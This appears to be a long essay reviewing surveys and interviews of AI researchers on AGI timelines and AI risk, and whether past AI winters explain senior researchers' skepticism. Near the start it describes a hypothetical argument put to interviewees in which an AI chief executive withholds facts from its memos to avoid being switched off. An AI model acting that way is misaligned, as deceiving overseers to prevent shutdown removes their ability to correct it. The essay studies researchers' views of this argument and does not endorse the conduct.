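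Gates asked researchers whether AI would ever be able to do every current job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's, and, if so, when. Gates then gave each researcher two arguments and asked if they were valid. Both resemble Russell's arguments about wrong objectives and off switches. In the alignment argument, an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to make money without exploiting anyone does something the owner never wanted. In the shutdown argument, the same AI notices that its plans would fail if people switched it off, so it leaves facts out of its memos to keep people's approval.

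Fifty-five researchers accepted the alignment argument and 40 did not, while 55 accepted the shutdown argument and 36 did not. The rest gave no clear answer. About three-quarters said at some point that such capable AI would arrive eventually, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years.

These totals depend on generous coding. Interviewees who ever called an argument valid were counted as accepting it, and at least 18 of the 55 counted as accepting the alignment argument also rejected it during the conversation. One person did most of the coding, and Gates did not check all of it. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested or frustrated, although nearly everyone answered the questions about the two arguments.

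### Age, citations and universities

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for traits associated with accepting both arguments. Age made little difference. Researchers who rejected the arguments may have been a couple of years younger on average, contrary to the common belief that senior researchers are more skeptical. Academics and industry researchers also gave similar answers.

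Standing in the field seemed to matter more. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each, so an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Researchers who thought the arguments were invalid had a lower average h-index than those who accepted them. Researchers who expected AGI sooner also tended to have higher h-indices, but Gates calls this effect weak.

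The recommended interviewees may account for some of the difference. Gates wrote in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that these five were generally more senior and had thought about alignment an unusual amount. For example, if 40 randomly chosen people accepted the arguments, 40 rejected them, and each group averaged an h-index of 12, adding five researchers with an h-index of 50 to the first group would raise its average to about 16. The interviewees had a median h-index of only 8, so a few eminent people could easily shift an average.

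Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments. Among the 67 people with the necessary data, the Spearman rank correlation between university ranking and acceptance was -0.37, on a scale from -1 to 1. The correlation is negative because the rankings run from 1 for the best university toward 100. The link is modest, since university rank is associated with roughly 14% of the variation in acceptance (the square of the correlation).

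The correlation had a p-value of 0.002, which means that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about once in 500 tests. But it came from a table of more than 350 correlations, and Gates did not correct for the number of tests. Even if none of the variables were related, about 18 correlations would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and there would be a fair chance of one as low as 0.002. The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

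University rank is also a poor measure of seniority. A first-year doctoral student at a famous university scores higher than a distinguished professor at an obscure one. The ranking covered whole universities, so it may reveal little about a researcher's standing in AI. People at prominent universities may simply have had more chances to meet someone who worked on AI risk.

Two weaker correlations also count against the idea that senior researchers are more skeptical. Researchers who had started their doctorates longer ago were somewhat more likely to say that AGI would happen (a correlation of 0.24 among 78 people). Those in more senior positions were more likely to have heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Neither correlation would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the interviews show no sign that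 experience made researchers dismissive.

Researchers' subfields may have mattered more than their years of experience. Of 19 researchers in computer vision, 57% rejected the alignment argument, compared with 30% of 19 in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by earning rewards. One plausible reason is that people who design rewards have often watched a program earn them in ways nobody intended. However, Gates found the comparisons between subfields too chaotic to trust. The coders recorded no language researcher as expecting AGI within 50 years, and ChatGPT came out later that year, so people working close to a technology did not necessarily foresee its progress.

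### Why the interviewees disagreed

When Gates asked researchers why they disagreed, their common objections were not about past hype. If memories of that hype had made them skeptical, some of them should have mentioned it. Some interviewees thought developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work or catch problems by testing systems before release. Others pointed out that people also have conflicting goals, or thought alignment need not be perfect. Those who rejected the shutdown argument mostly said that developers would design the AI's objective differently or that people would supervise it. Those who thought AGI would never happen most often said they could not see it coming from current progress.

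Gates also asked some interviewees how they would like to change their colleagues' opinions. Of the 41 who answered, 13 said that AI was overhyped, and 18 wanted their colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. Researchers could complain about hype in 2022 without remembering 1973 or 1988.

In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, because researchers did not understand how their networks worked and small changes to an image could fool the networks. The neuroscientist also warned that any process looks exponential at first if it eventually levels off. Gates, the interviewer, replied that AI had been through several booms and busts and might see another. The neuroscientist didn't address that history, and said it would be "a very long time before people get tired of AI".

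The same neuroscientist had begun by saying, "I always have trouble speculating with things like this." That could be a professional habit, or just an admission that it is hard to guess 50 years ahead. When Gates presented the alignment argument, the neuroscientist answered, "I completely agree." They doubted that AGI was near but still accepted an argument that it would be dangerous.

David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was more worried. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), he guessed that expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well in five or ten years, and feared that machines might make themselves more powerful in a runaway process. He compared humanity's likely position to that of monkeys, whose future now depends on people. Two interviews cannot establish how common either outlook was. A proper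 count of how often interviewees brought up AI winters would require searching the transcripts, which 83 of the researchers agreed to share.

Gates found almost no traits that predicted which interviewees would change their minds. After the first interviews, however, Gates had written in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that older, established people have more developed views of the world and are harder to persuade. Such impressions may be one reason senior researchers have a reputation for skepticism, since a professor who argues back for an hour is more memorable than a student who nods, even if both end up equally concerned.

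Many interviewees had not heard the arguments before, so they had not been silently rejecting them. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and 30 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had not heard of it before the interview. When Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, 82 replied, and 42 of them said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though it is unclear whether it made them more worried. Either a professional norm or a crowded curriculum could have kept the subject out of their training.

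### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the largest surveys that bear on seniority. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences, and received 352, 738 and 2,778 responses. The surveys asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and how good or bad its long-run effects would be, giving human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

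*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, compared forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by two measures of seniority, citation count and time since starting a doctorate. Neither predicted when respondents expected HLMI. Differences between regions of the world were much larger.

The main evidence on seniority and concern about risk comes from *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a later analysis of the 2022 survey. It compares researchers who had up to five years of experience with those who had more. The early-career group saw greater risk from HLMI. Gates, looking at the same graphs, notes that the difference goes in the same direction on three questions but varies in size. This comparison is the best support for the belief that senior researchers are the skeptics.

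The size of the difference is hard to judge because the analysis counted people as concerned if they gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome such as human extinction. In 2022 the median respondent gave exactly 5% to an extremely bad outcome, so a small change in typical answers would move many people across the cutoff. If every junior researcher had answered 5% and every senior researcher 4%, the analysis would have shown all the juniors and none of the seniors as concerned.

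The wording of the questions also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and others how probable HLMI was within a given number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the first group expected HLMI in 29 years and the second in 46.

A gap of 17 years can easily distort a comparison between small groups. Suppose that 20 of 30 senior researchers got the wording that produces 46 years, while 20 of 30 juniors got the one that produces 29. A simple average would put the seniors at about 40 years and the juniors at about 35, even if seniority had no effect. Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely in a large sample. But AI Impacts also gave different questions to different people to keep the survey short, so fewer people answered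 each question than took the survey.

Respondents who had thought more about HLMI were more concerned about it and more eager for safety research. Thinking about the subject may have worried them, or worried people may have thought about it more. Younger researchers trained while people were openly discussing AI risk, so they may have given it more thought. If so, the early-career group might have been more concerned because of what they had read, rather than because the winters had left older researchers skeptical.

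*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also cites Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student who had talked to more than 100 academics about AI safety and found the less experienced ones more sympathetic. This agrees with the survey, but he sought out the conversations as an advocate of AI safety, and younger academics may have found it easier to agree with a fellow student.

### The most-cited researchers

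Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers that Etzioni tried to refute. It was part of a larger comparison they made in 2012 and 2013 and published in 2014. They also asked the same questions of people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on AGI, and members of the Greek association for AI. Each person estimated when HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI slightly differently from AI Impacts, as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

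The most-cited researchers were not much more skeptical about dates than the other groups. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2050, the same as the Greek group's, compared with 2048 for the philosophers' conference and 2040 for the AGI conferences. For a 90% chance, their median was 2070, earlier than every other group's except the AGI conferences'.

The most-cited researchers gave, on average, an 8% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad effect on humanity, compared with 18% at the philosophers' conference and 24% at the AGI conferences. But people chose to attend those conferences because the subject interested them. Members of the Greek association, the closest group to a sample of ordinary AI researchers, gave only 6%. So eminent researchers may have been less worried than AGI enthusiasts but no less worried than their less famous colleagues. Only 29 of the most-cited researchers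 and 26 members of the Greek association replied, which is too few to be sure. Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows also surveyed eminent researchers, but it included no junior researchers to compare them with.

### Familiarity with the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested a different explanation, that skeptics are unfamiliar with AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Some participants were safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

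Many respondents did not know the field's basic terms, such as *instrumental convergence*, the usual name for Omohundro's idea about self-preservation. Some 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Those who knew less about it were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only 0.23 in size, or about 5% of the variation. Respondents differed more on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among those familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

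The evidence is thin for Field's suggestion that skepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from disagreeing with it. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and they knew the terms and worried about the risks, so they could have produced much of the correlation by themselves. People who find the arguments foolish also have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Respondents' opinions barely changed after Field had them read a short passage, which for some was an explanation of the risk by Russell. That result hardly supports the idea that skeptics only need information, though a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

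Field's respondents also treated the timing of AGI and the dangers of AI as separate issues. 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI.

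One written comment comes close to the argument about past hype. A respondent complained that a forecast extrapolating from recent growth in AI resembled Kurzweil's books, which predicted human-level intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. The respondent had evidently learned from an earlier example to distrust this kind of reasoning, but the complaint was about a forecasting method and did not mention the winters.

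Field recorded how long people had worked in machine learning, with a median of about five years for academics, but compared beliefs by type of job rather than by experience. Industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to say that people overstate the risks, and safety researchers were far less likely to.

### Surveys that do not report career stage

In a much larger survey, researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analyzed mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) and hype (5.1%) each came up more often.

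Karanam concludes from this that most researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. That does not follow, because the question was about people's greatest worry. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in 40 years and expects mass unemployment in five might well answer "jobs". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which is compatible with the London result. The London survey does show that few researchers think of extinction first. The share who did was about the same in universities and companies, but Karanam does not compare junior and senior researchers.

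The 2025 AAAI survey has the same gap, because its published results do not separate respondents by age or experience. Most respondents were academics (67%) and most were in North America (53%), according to The Decoder, but the 76% who thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI could have been professors, students or a mixture. In the same survey, 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, though 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

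The survey's 79% figure about perception and reality is based on only about 171 people who answered that part, so it represents about 135 people, or 28% of everyone surveyed. *AI Perception vs. Reality* acknowledges that these people chose to answer that part, and researchers annoyed by hype had more reason to do so. Most of them also thought that hype was steering research, and 78% wanted the community to check claims about AI. Researchers could want such checks at any stage of their careers and with any view of AI risk.

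### Where the studies conflict

| Study | Sample | Measure of seniority | Effect on expected dates | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups, including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers | Citations | Most-cited gave 2050 for a 50% chance; other groups gave 2040 to 2050 | Most-cited gave an 8% chance of an extremely bad outcome; other groups gave 6% to 24% |
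| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 conference authors | Citations; years since starting a doctorate | None found | Not compared |
| Gates, 2022 | 97 researchers, 92 of them chosen at random | Age; h-index; university rank | Little by age; slightly earlier with a higher h-index | Little by age; greater with a higher h-index or at a higher-ranked university |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 conference authors | Five years of experience or less, against more | Not compared | Greater among early-career researchers |
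| Field, 2025 | 111 researchers and engineers | Years of experience, recorded only | Not compared | Not compared |
| University College London | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | None reported | Not asked | Not compared |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 respondents, mostly academics | None reported | Not compared | Not compared |

The surveys and interviews conflict most clearly on how concern about AI risk varies with seniority. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, less experienced researchers were more worried. In Gates's interviews, conducted a few months earlier with people from the same conferences, age made little difference, and better-cited researchers were more sympathetic to the concern.

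The interviews and the survey may have produced different results partly because they measured different things. A 30-year-old can have a higher h-index than a 55-year-old, so a young field with many such people could produce both results. The studies also measured concern differently. Gates asked whether an argument was valid, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of a catastrophe. A senior researcher who accepted that a badly specified AI would be dangerous, but put the chance of extinction at 1%, could count as sympathetic in the interviews and unconcerned in the survey. The difference could also be due to chance, since some of the groups were small.

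Two summaries of the same 2022 survey data disagree about whether academics or industry researchers worry more about catastrophe. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that academics were more concerned about existential risk, while industry researchers were more concerned about people's inability to control AI. Gates, who relied on the same analysis, describes industry researchers as more worried about both an extremely bad outcome and loss of control. The survey asked about catastrophe in several ways, so the two summaries may refer to different questions. But if the answer depends on the question, there is probably no strong difference between the groups.

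The studies agree more on dates. Three of them compared expected dates, and none found that senior or highly cited researchers expected human-level AI much later than others. This is some evidence against long experience in AI making researchers expect it later, at least among those who still publish at conferences.

### How few veterans of the winters took part

The people in these studies were mostly too young to have lived through the events that supposedly made researchers cautious. Gates's median interviewee was about 30 and the oldest about 56. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, and only three were full professors. Of the 81 with data on career length, the most senior had started a doctorate 29 years earlier, in about 1993. None of those 81 had been a doctoral student when Lighthill wrote his report or when the expert systems companies failed, though a few could have trained in the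 lean years that followed.

The five-year split in the AI Impacts data is no better for this purpose, because it puts someone who entered the field in 2015, during the deep learning boom, in the same experienced group as someone who entered in 1985. The field has grown so much that the recent entrants in this group must greatly outnumber the older ones. If the experienced group was less worried, that probably had more to do with people who had only known success than with people who had lived through a winter.

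A study of how the winters affected opinion would have to look for a *cohort effect*, a difference in opinion that comes from when people entered the field. This is hard to separate from the effect of age in a single survey, because the people who entered first are usually also the oldest. A researcher who joined AI in 1987 at 25 was 60 in 2022, and might have been cautious because of the crash or because of age. Comparing that person with a 60-year-old who moved into AI from physics in 2010 would help separate the two. None of these studies made such a comparison, and most had too few people of that age to try.

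Lists of recent conference authors also leave out researchers who have retired or who quit AI when funding ran out. Those who quit may be the people whose views the winters shaped most.

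## Whether the winters caused the skepticism

Even if a new survey found that AI researchers in their sixties were far more skeptical than those in their thirties, it would not show that the winters caused the difference.

### Age, cohort and period

People who study how opinions or health change over time distinguish cohort effects from age and period effects, which *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines. An *age effect* is a change that comes with getting older. A *period effect* is a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time. The release of ChatGPT may have caused one. The claim that living through a winter made researchers skeptical is a claim about a cohort effect, which must remain after accounting for age and period effects.

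A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort, because a respondent's age determines their birth year. For the same reason, it also cannot separate the effects of years in the field from those of year of entry.

Repeating the survey only partly helps. Suppose skepticism rises one point with each year of age and one point with each later birth year, but falls one point for everyone with each calendar year. A researcher who answers again ten years later has gained ten points from aging and lost ten from the change in calendar year. Within one survey, someone ten years older than a colleague has ten more points for age and ten fewer for birth year. Everyone therefore gives the same answer, as they would if none of the three influences existed. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows algebraically that trends of any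 size can cancel out like this. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009), which uses a similar example about American party loyalties, concludes that the problem has no general solution.

*Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that departures from a steady trend are easier to identify. A 2022 survey might find, for example, that people who started doctorates between 1987 and 1993 were ten points more skeptical than those who started just before or after. If they all started at 25, this bump would appear at ages 54 to 60. If a 2032 survey found it at ages 64 to 70, it would have followed the people, as a cohort effect should. If it was still at ages 54 to 60, the cause would be something about that stage of life.

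### How few respondents remember a winter

Like Gates's interviewees, most respondents to the larger surveys are too young to have worked through a winter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a median career of six years among respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. On average, its respondents had finished a first degree in about 2009, and a third were still doctoral students.

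More experienced people are also less likely to reply. In 2016, authors who did not answer had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for those who did.

A few veterans do take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, lists Bart Selman and John Laird among the participants who agreed to be named. But so few people can hardly change the average. If 2% of the respondents had worked through the late 1980s, and all of them gave no chance to an extremely bad outcome, the average for everyone else would be about 9.2%, compared with the reported 9.0% for all respondents.

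Most skeptics in the surveys therefore never lived through a winter. If the memory of one influenced them, somebody must have passed it on. Some testimony suggests this happened. Crevier wrote of older researchers warning younger ones in the 1980s, and someone advised Mitchell to keep "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. Textbooks and referees are other likely routes, but the evidence for them is weaker. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading about the winters changes what students expect, and the complaints about reviewing from the 1970s and 1980s do not include any case of a paper being rejected for discussing human-level AI.

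People can also pass on a habit without the history behind it. A student who heard the audience in Phoenix laugh at Etzioni's remark about Bostrom's missing data could learn what the profession respected without ever having heard of Lighthill. This makes the winter explanation harder to refute or confirm, since researchers who never mention the winters might still have inherited their effects, but the habit they inherited could also have begun for other reasons.

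The winters could have changed what researchers believe or only what they will say in public, and anonymous surveys can test only the first. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, while 33% had thought about it little or very little. Many researchers were evidently considering a question that their profession supposedly discouraged, though that norm was already weakening by then.

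Their private forecasts could also change quickly. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. By late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047. A new generation could not have replaced the old one in fourteen months, so the later shift was mostly a period effect. Any skepticism researchers had inherited from the winters did not stop them from changing their forecasts when machines improved.

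### Asia and North America

Countries experienced AI's booms and busts differently, so comparing their researchers is another way to look for a cause. In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degrees in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The gap was slightly larger between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

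The winter explanation fits this difference only in part. American researchers went through both the military's new restrictions in the 1970s and the crash of the 1980s, neither of which directly affected Chinese laboratories. But Asia had disappointments of its own, including Japan's national project. Britain, where the Lighthill report ended most government support for AI, belongs to the European group, whose forecasts fell between the other two. After adjusting for citations, seniority, gender and question wording, Grace and colleagues found that European respondents expected a wait about 1.7 times as long as Asian respondents did, and North Americans about 2.9 times as long. This is only a rough test, because Europe contains many countries with different histories.

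The regional difference also varied by task. Asian and North American respondents agreed to within half a year on when machines could drive trucks. Europeans expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 80 years, sooner than Asians (109 years) or North Americans (124). Memories of failed promises might make people doubt general intelligence more than self-driving trucks, but they don't explain why Europeans were the most optimistic about automating AI research.

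A bigger difficulty is that most of the respondents from Asia had worked with Western advisers and colleagues. In the 2019 survey, 39% had taken a first degree in Asia, but only 9% had taken or were taking a doctorate there. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a similar sample of AI researchers, in which 49% came from Asia and 18% lived there. If researchers learned caution mainly through doctoral training and peer review, this group should have learned it too. The gap in views suggests that something earlier in life mattered more, such as undergraduate teaching or general attitudes to technology. People who move abroad for a research career may also be unusually optimistic about their field.

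Some of the gap between continents may come from how people read the question. In 2016, asking about all occupations instead of all tasks raised the average forecast from 45 years to 122, a bigger difference than the gap itself. A modest regional difference in how people understood "every task" could therefore have had a large effect on the forecasts.

Later surveys found a weaker version of the same pattern. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that people with first degrees in Asia expected a wait 49% shorter than North Americans did, although their regression coefficient implies about 38%. They ask anyone citing this result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. In 2023, the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The comparison groups differ, so comparing these numbers may overstate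 how much the gap shrank.

Regional differences in concern about risk are smaller and less consistent. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10% for the Asian group and 5% for the North American and European groups. But when it asked how good or bad HLMI would be, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% for both the Asian and North American groups. The answers to the second question don't suggest that the winters taught Western researchers to dismiss warnings as well as promises.

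### Neural networks and symbolic AI

During the lean years, symbolic AI researchers, who wrote programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, saw the expert systems industry fail. Neural network researchers had promised investors less, but Conitzer recalls that most of the field dismissed their approach. If breaking promises makes researchers more cautious, the symbolic AI researchers who lived through those years should be more skeptical than the neural network researchers.

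The best-known people in both groups disagree among themselves. Among neural network researchers, Hinton and Bengio warn about AI while LeCun does not. Among symbolic researchers, Feigenbaum called talk of superintelligence ridiculous, but Nilsson urged his colleagues to pursue human-level AI, and Minsky warned in 1984 that powerful machines might put their own goals first. Etzioni's 2016 poll included people from both groups, but nobody sorted the answers by research background.

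Broader surveys suggest that a researcher's specialty makes little difference to when they expect HLMI. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI experts Walsh surveyed and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning authors in the 2016 survey. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey to conferences such as AAAI's, which cover reasoning and planning as well as learning. Respondents from the two original machine learning conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample.

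None of these comparisons isolates veterans of the winters. Even a survey that did would have to account for who stayed in the field. People who worked on neural networks through the 1990s probably expected them to succeed, while many who doubted them had left.

### Other explanations

At least six other explanations could account for some of the skepticism. Each overlaps with the winter explanation but also makes its own predictions.

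| Explanation | What it predicts in common with the winters | What it predicts that the winters do not |
|---|---|---|
| Sound technical judgment | Late forecasts and demands for evidence | Veterans and newcomers change their minds together when machines improve |
| Narrow specialization | Little discussion of AGI | Researchers avoid other broad questions too, including ones nobody made promises about |
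| Links with science fiction and futurists | Ridicule of speculation | The same claim gets a better hearing from a respected insider |
| Reluctance to think ill of one's own work | Dismissal of warnings | Researchers readily believe forecasts of great benefits |
| Funding interests | Resentment of warnings | Opinions depend on who pays researchers now |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Little concern about risk | Concern rises when people learn the arguments |

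The sudden change in forecasts in 2023 is good evidence that technical judgment shaped researchers' skepticism, as is Michie's survey, which found doubt about early arrival before the funding losses of 1973. But although researchers were reacting to evidence, they hadn't worked out precise forecasts. In 2023, they still gave even odds of HLMI in either 17 or 34 years, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question.

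Technical beliefs may also explain some of the skepticism about AI risk. Field found that respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that others overstate the risks. These respondents and the people warning about AI seem to disagree about what kind of thing AI is. The respondents could hold their view without knowing anything about AI's history.

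Specialization explains an episode that the winters do not. At the Phoenix conference in 2016, Conitzer sat on a panel where Max Tegmark asked whether people would want a virtual assistant to be conscious. Nobody took up the question. AI had not lost its funding over promises of conscious assistants, so the memory of broken promises was not an obvious reason to avoid the question. Conitzer also writes that computer scientists in general tend to think in short time frames, and most of them work in areas that never had a winter. Gates found that researchers considering work on alignment wanted projects close to their existing skills.

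Responses to Russell's argument about badly specified objectives fit this explanation too. In 2016, 70% of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said working on that problem was less valuable at the time than working on other AI problems. People who thought the warning was hype would have been more likely to deny that the problem was real, as 11% did.

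The association with science fiction is harder to separate from the winters, because both make speculation embarrassing. Conitzer mentions researchers' frustration that so many news stories about AI use pictures from *The Terminator*. In 2023, 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of films or exaggerated news reports, but the survey had no question about this.

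Some researchers are also confident that their work will turn out well. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents gave no chance to HLMI having a neutral or bad effect on humanity. If the winters had taught them to distrust big promises, they should have doubted that a good outcome was certain, so reluctance to think ill of their own work explains their confidence better. That reluctance does not explain the views of the majority, who gave some weight to bad outcomes.

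There is less evidence that funding interests caused the skepticism. Industry researchers have an obvious financial stake in AI, yet in 2023 they and academics gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%. But academics also depend on money for AI research, so a shared financial interest may have influenced both groups.

Unfamiliarity probably matters, but its effect is difficult to measure. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. A table in the same paper shows a much larger difference. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had not. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall figure of 38% giving at least 10%, because almost none of the respondents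 in between could have given a chance that high.

As in the 2022 survey, the worry may have come first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the difference between the audience's estimates and those of AI researchers partly to who chose to attend.

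The winters are still a plausible reason why established researchers avoided giving dates in public, especially in the 1990s. Nilsson's colleagues told him they feared losing their respectability. The evidence that the winters shaped what most researchers privately believed by the 2010s is much weaker, and the evidence that they explain doubts that AI is dangerous is weakest of all. Specialization and disagreement about how AI would behave are better supported explanations for those doubts.

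### Studies that could settle it

A survey of veterans would have to happen soon, because someone who started a doctorate at 25 in 1985 is now about 66. It should include people who left AI, and it should record when each person entered the field, who advised them, and whether the person or the adviser lost funding. Zhang and colleagues provide a small example of how to follow individuals over time. They matched the answers of 49 people who took part in both 2016 and 2019, and found that the group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily have been due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, one of the surveys reviewed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), could also ask its members about their careers.

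Other fields have tried several ways around the problem of age, period and cohort. *Blame it on my youth*, a study of attitudes to immigration, puts people into five-year birth groups so that a group and a survey date no longer determine an exact age. This allows an estimate, but only with an added assumption about how the groups behave. *Beliefs about harms of cigarette smoking among Norwegian adults* instead replaces the survey year with the real price of cigarettes, a measurable influence that changed over time.

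A study of AI could similarly look at how funding changed in each person's specialty during their first five years, instead of the year they entered. Someone who began work on expert systems in 1988 entered a collapsing industry, while someone of the same age who began work on databases that year did not. If people in the first position were consistently more skeptical than those in the second, neither age nor date could explain the difference. Comparing their students in the same way would show whether advisers passed their skepticism on.

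Old reviews and grant decisions would be better evidence of how the profession enforced caution. Suppose that before 1987 an agency funded 40% of ordinary AI proposals and 30% of those that mentioned human-level AI, and that afterwards it funded 25% and 5%. The success rate would have fallen by 15 percentage points for ordinary proposals and by 25 for the ambitious ones, a difference of 10 points.

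The reviewers' reasons would matter as much as the totals. Comments that people in AI had made such promises before would support the winter explanation. An objection that the proposed method could not work would instead support the view that reviewers were making a technical judgment. Researchers would also have to count proposals about AI's dangers separately from those that promised human-level AI.

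## Whether past overpromising is evidence against present claims

A reviewer in 1990 who rejected a proposal because people in AI had made similar promises before might have been reasoning well, whether or not an AI winter had taught the reviewer to think that way. The argument is that experts have wrongly said since the 1950s that human-level AI was near, so experts who say it now are probably wrong too.

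Mitchell gives the best reason to take this argument seriously. She blames the repeated cycles partly on researchers' limited understanding of intelligence. If their understanding is still limited, new forecasts probably contain the old errors. Earlier forecasters also thought they had good grounds for confidence. Simon could point to programs that proved theorems, and Moravec to steady growth in computing power. Someone who now points to language models is offering the same kind of reason, and a skeptic can fairly ask why this one is better.

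### False alarms and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much evidence should change a probability. Suppose that, before hearing any forecasts, we give AGI a 10% chance of being near, meaning that it will arrive within 20 years. Suppose leading researchers have a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, AGI is near in 100, and researchers announce it in 90 of those. It is not near in the other 900, but they announce it in 540. Of the 630 announcements, 90 are correct, so an announcement should raise our estimate from 10% to about 14%.

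An alarm from a field with a bad record is therefore weak evidence, but it still raises the estimate slightly, from 10% to 14%. If researchers were equally likely to announce AGI whether or not it was near, the estimate would stay at 10%. A history of false alarms cannot by itself push the estimate below 10%. It would fall only if researchers were less likely to announce AGI when it is near than when it is not. Companies might keep quiet as they got close, for example, but that is a different argument from the one about hype.

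Silence would be more informative than an announcement in this example. Researchers say nothing in 10 of the 100 cases where AGI is near and in 360 of the 900 where it is not, so silence lowers the estimate from 10% to under 3%. Anyone who would be reassured by silence therefore has to be at least a little worried by an announcement.

The false alarm rate of 0.6 may also be too high, because experts seem to have published few such forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. With a rate of 0.3, the same announcement would raise the estimate from 10% to 25%. On the other hand, many announcements add little if researchers are repeating each other. At the original rates, two independent announcements would raise the estimate from 10% to 20%, but the second would add nothing if it merely repeated the first.

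A skeptic who thinks AGI is almost certainly not near therefore also needs the premise that near-term AGI was very unlikely to begin with. That premise needs its own support, such as a technical reason to think the problem is very hard.

The skeptic might answer that the burden of proof lies with people who predict a transformation. *Making AI Inevitable* agrees that this burden is heavy for people who think a transformation is inevitable, but distinguishes them from people like Bostrom, who think only that one is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance is claiming even less. Someone who is confident that AGI won't arrive also bears a burden of proof.

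### Seventy years without success

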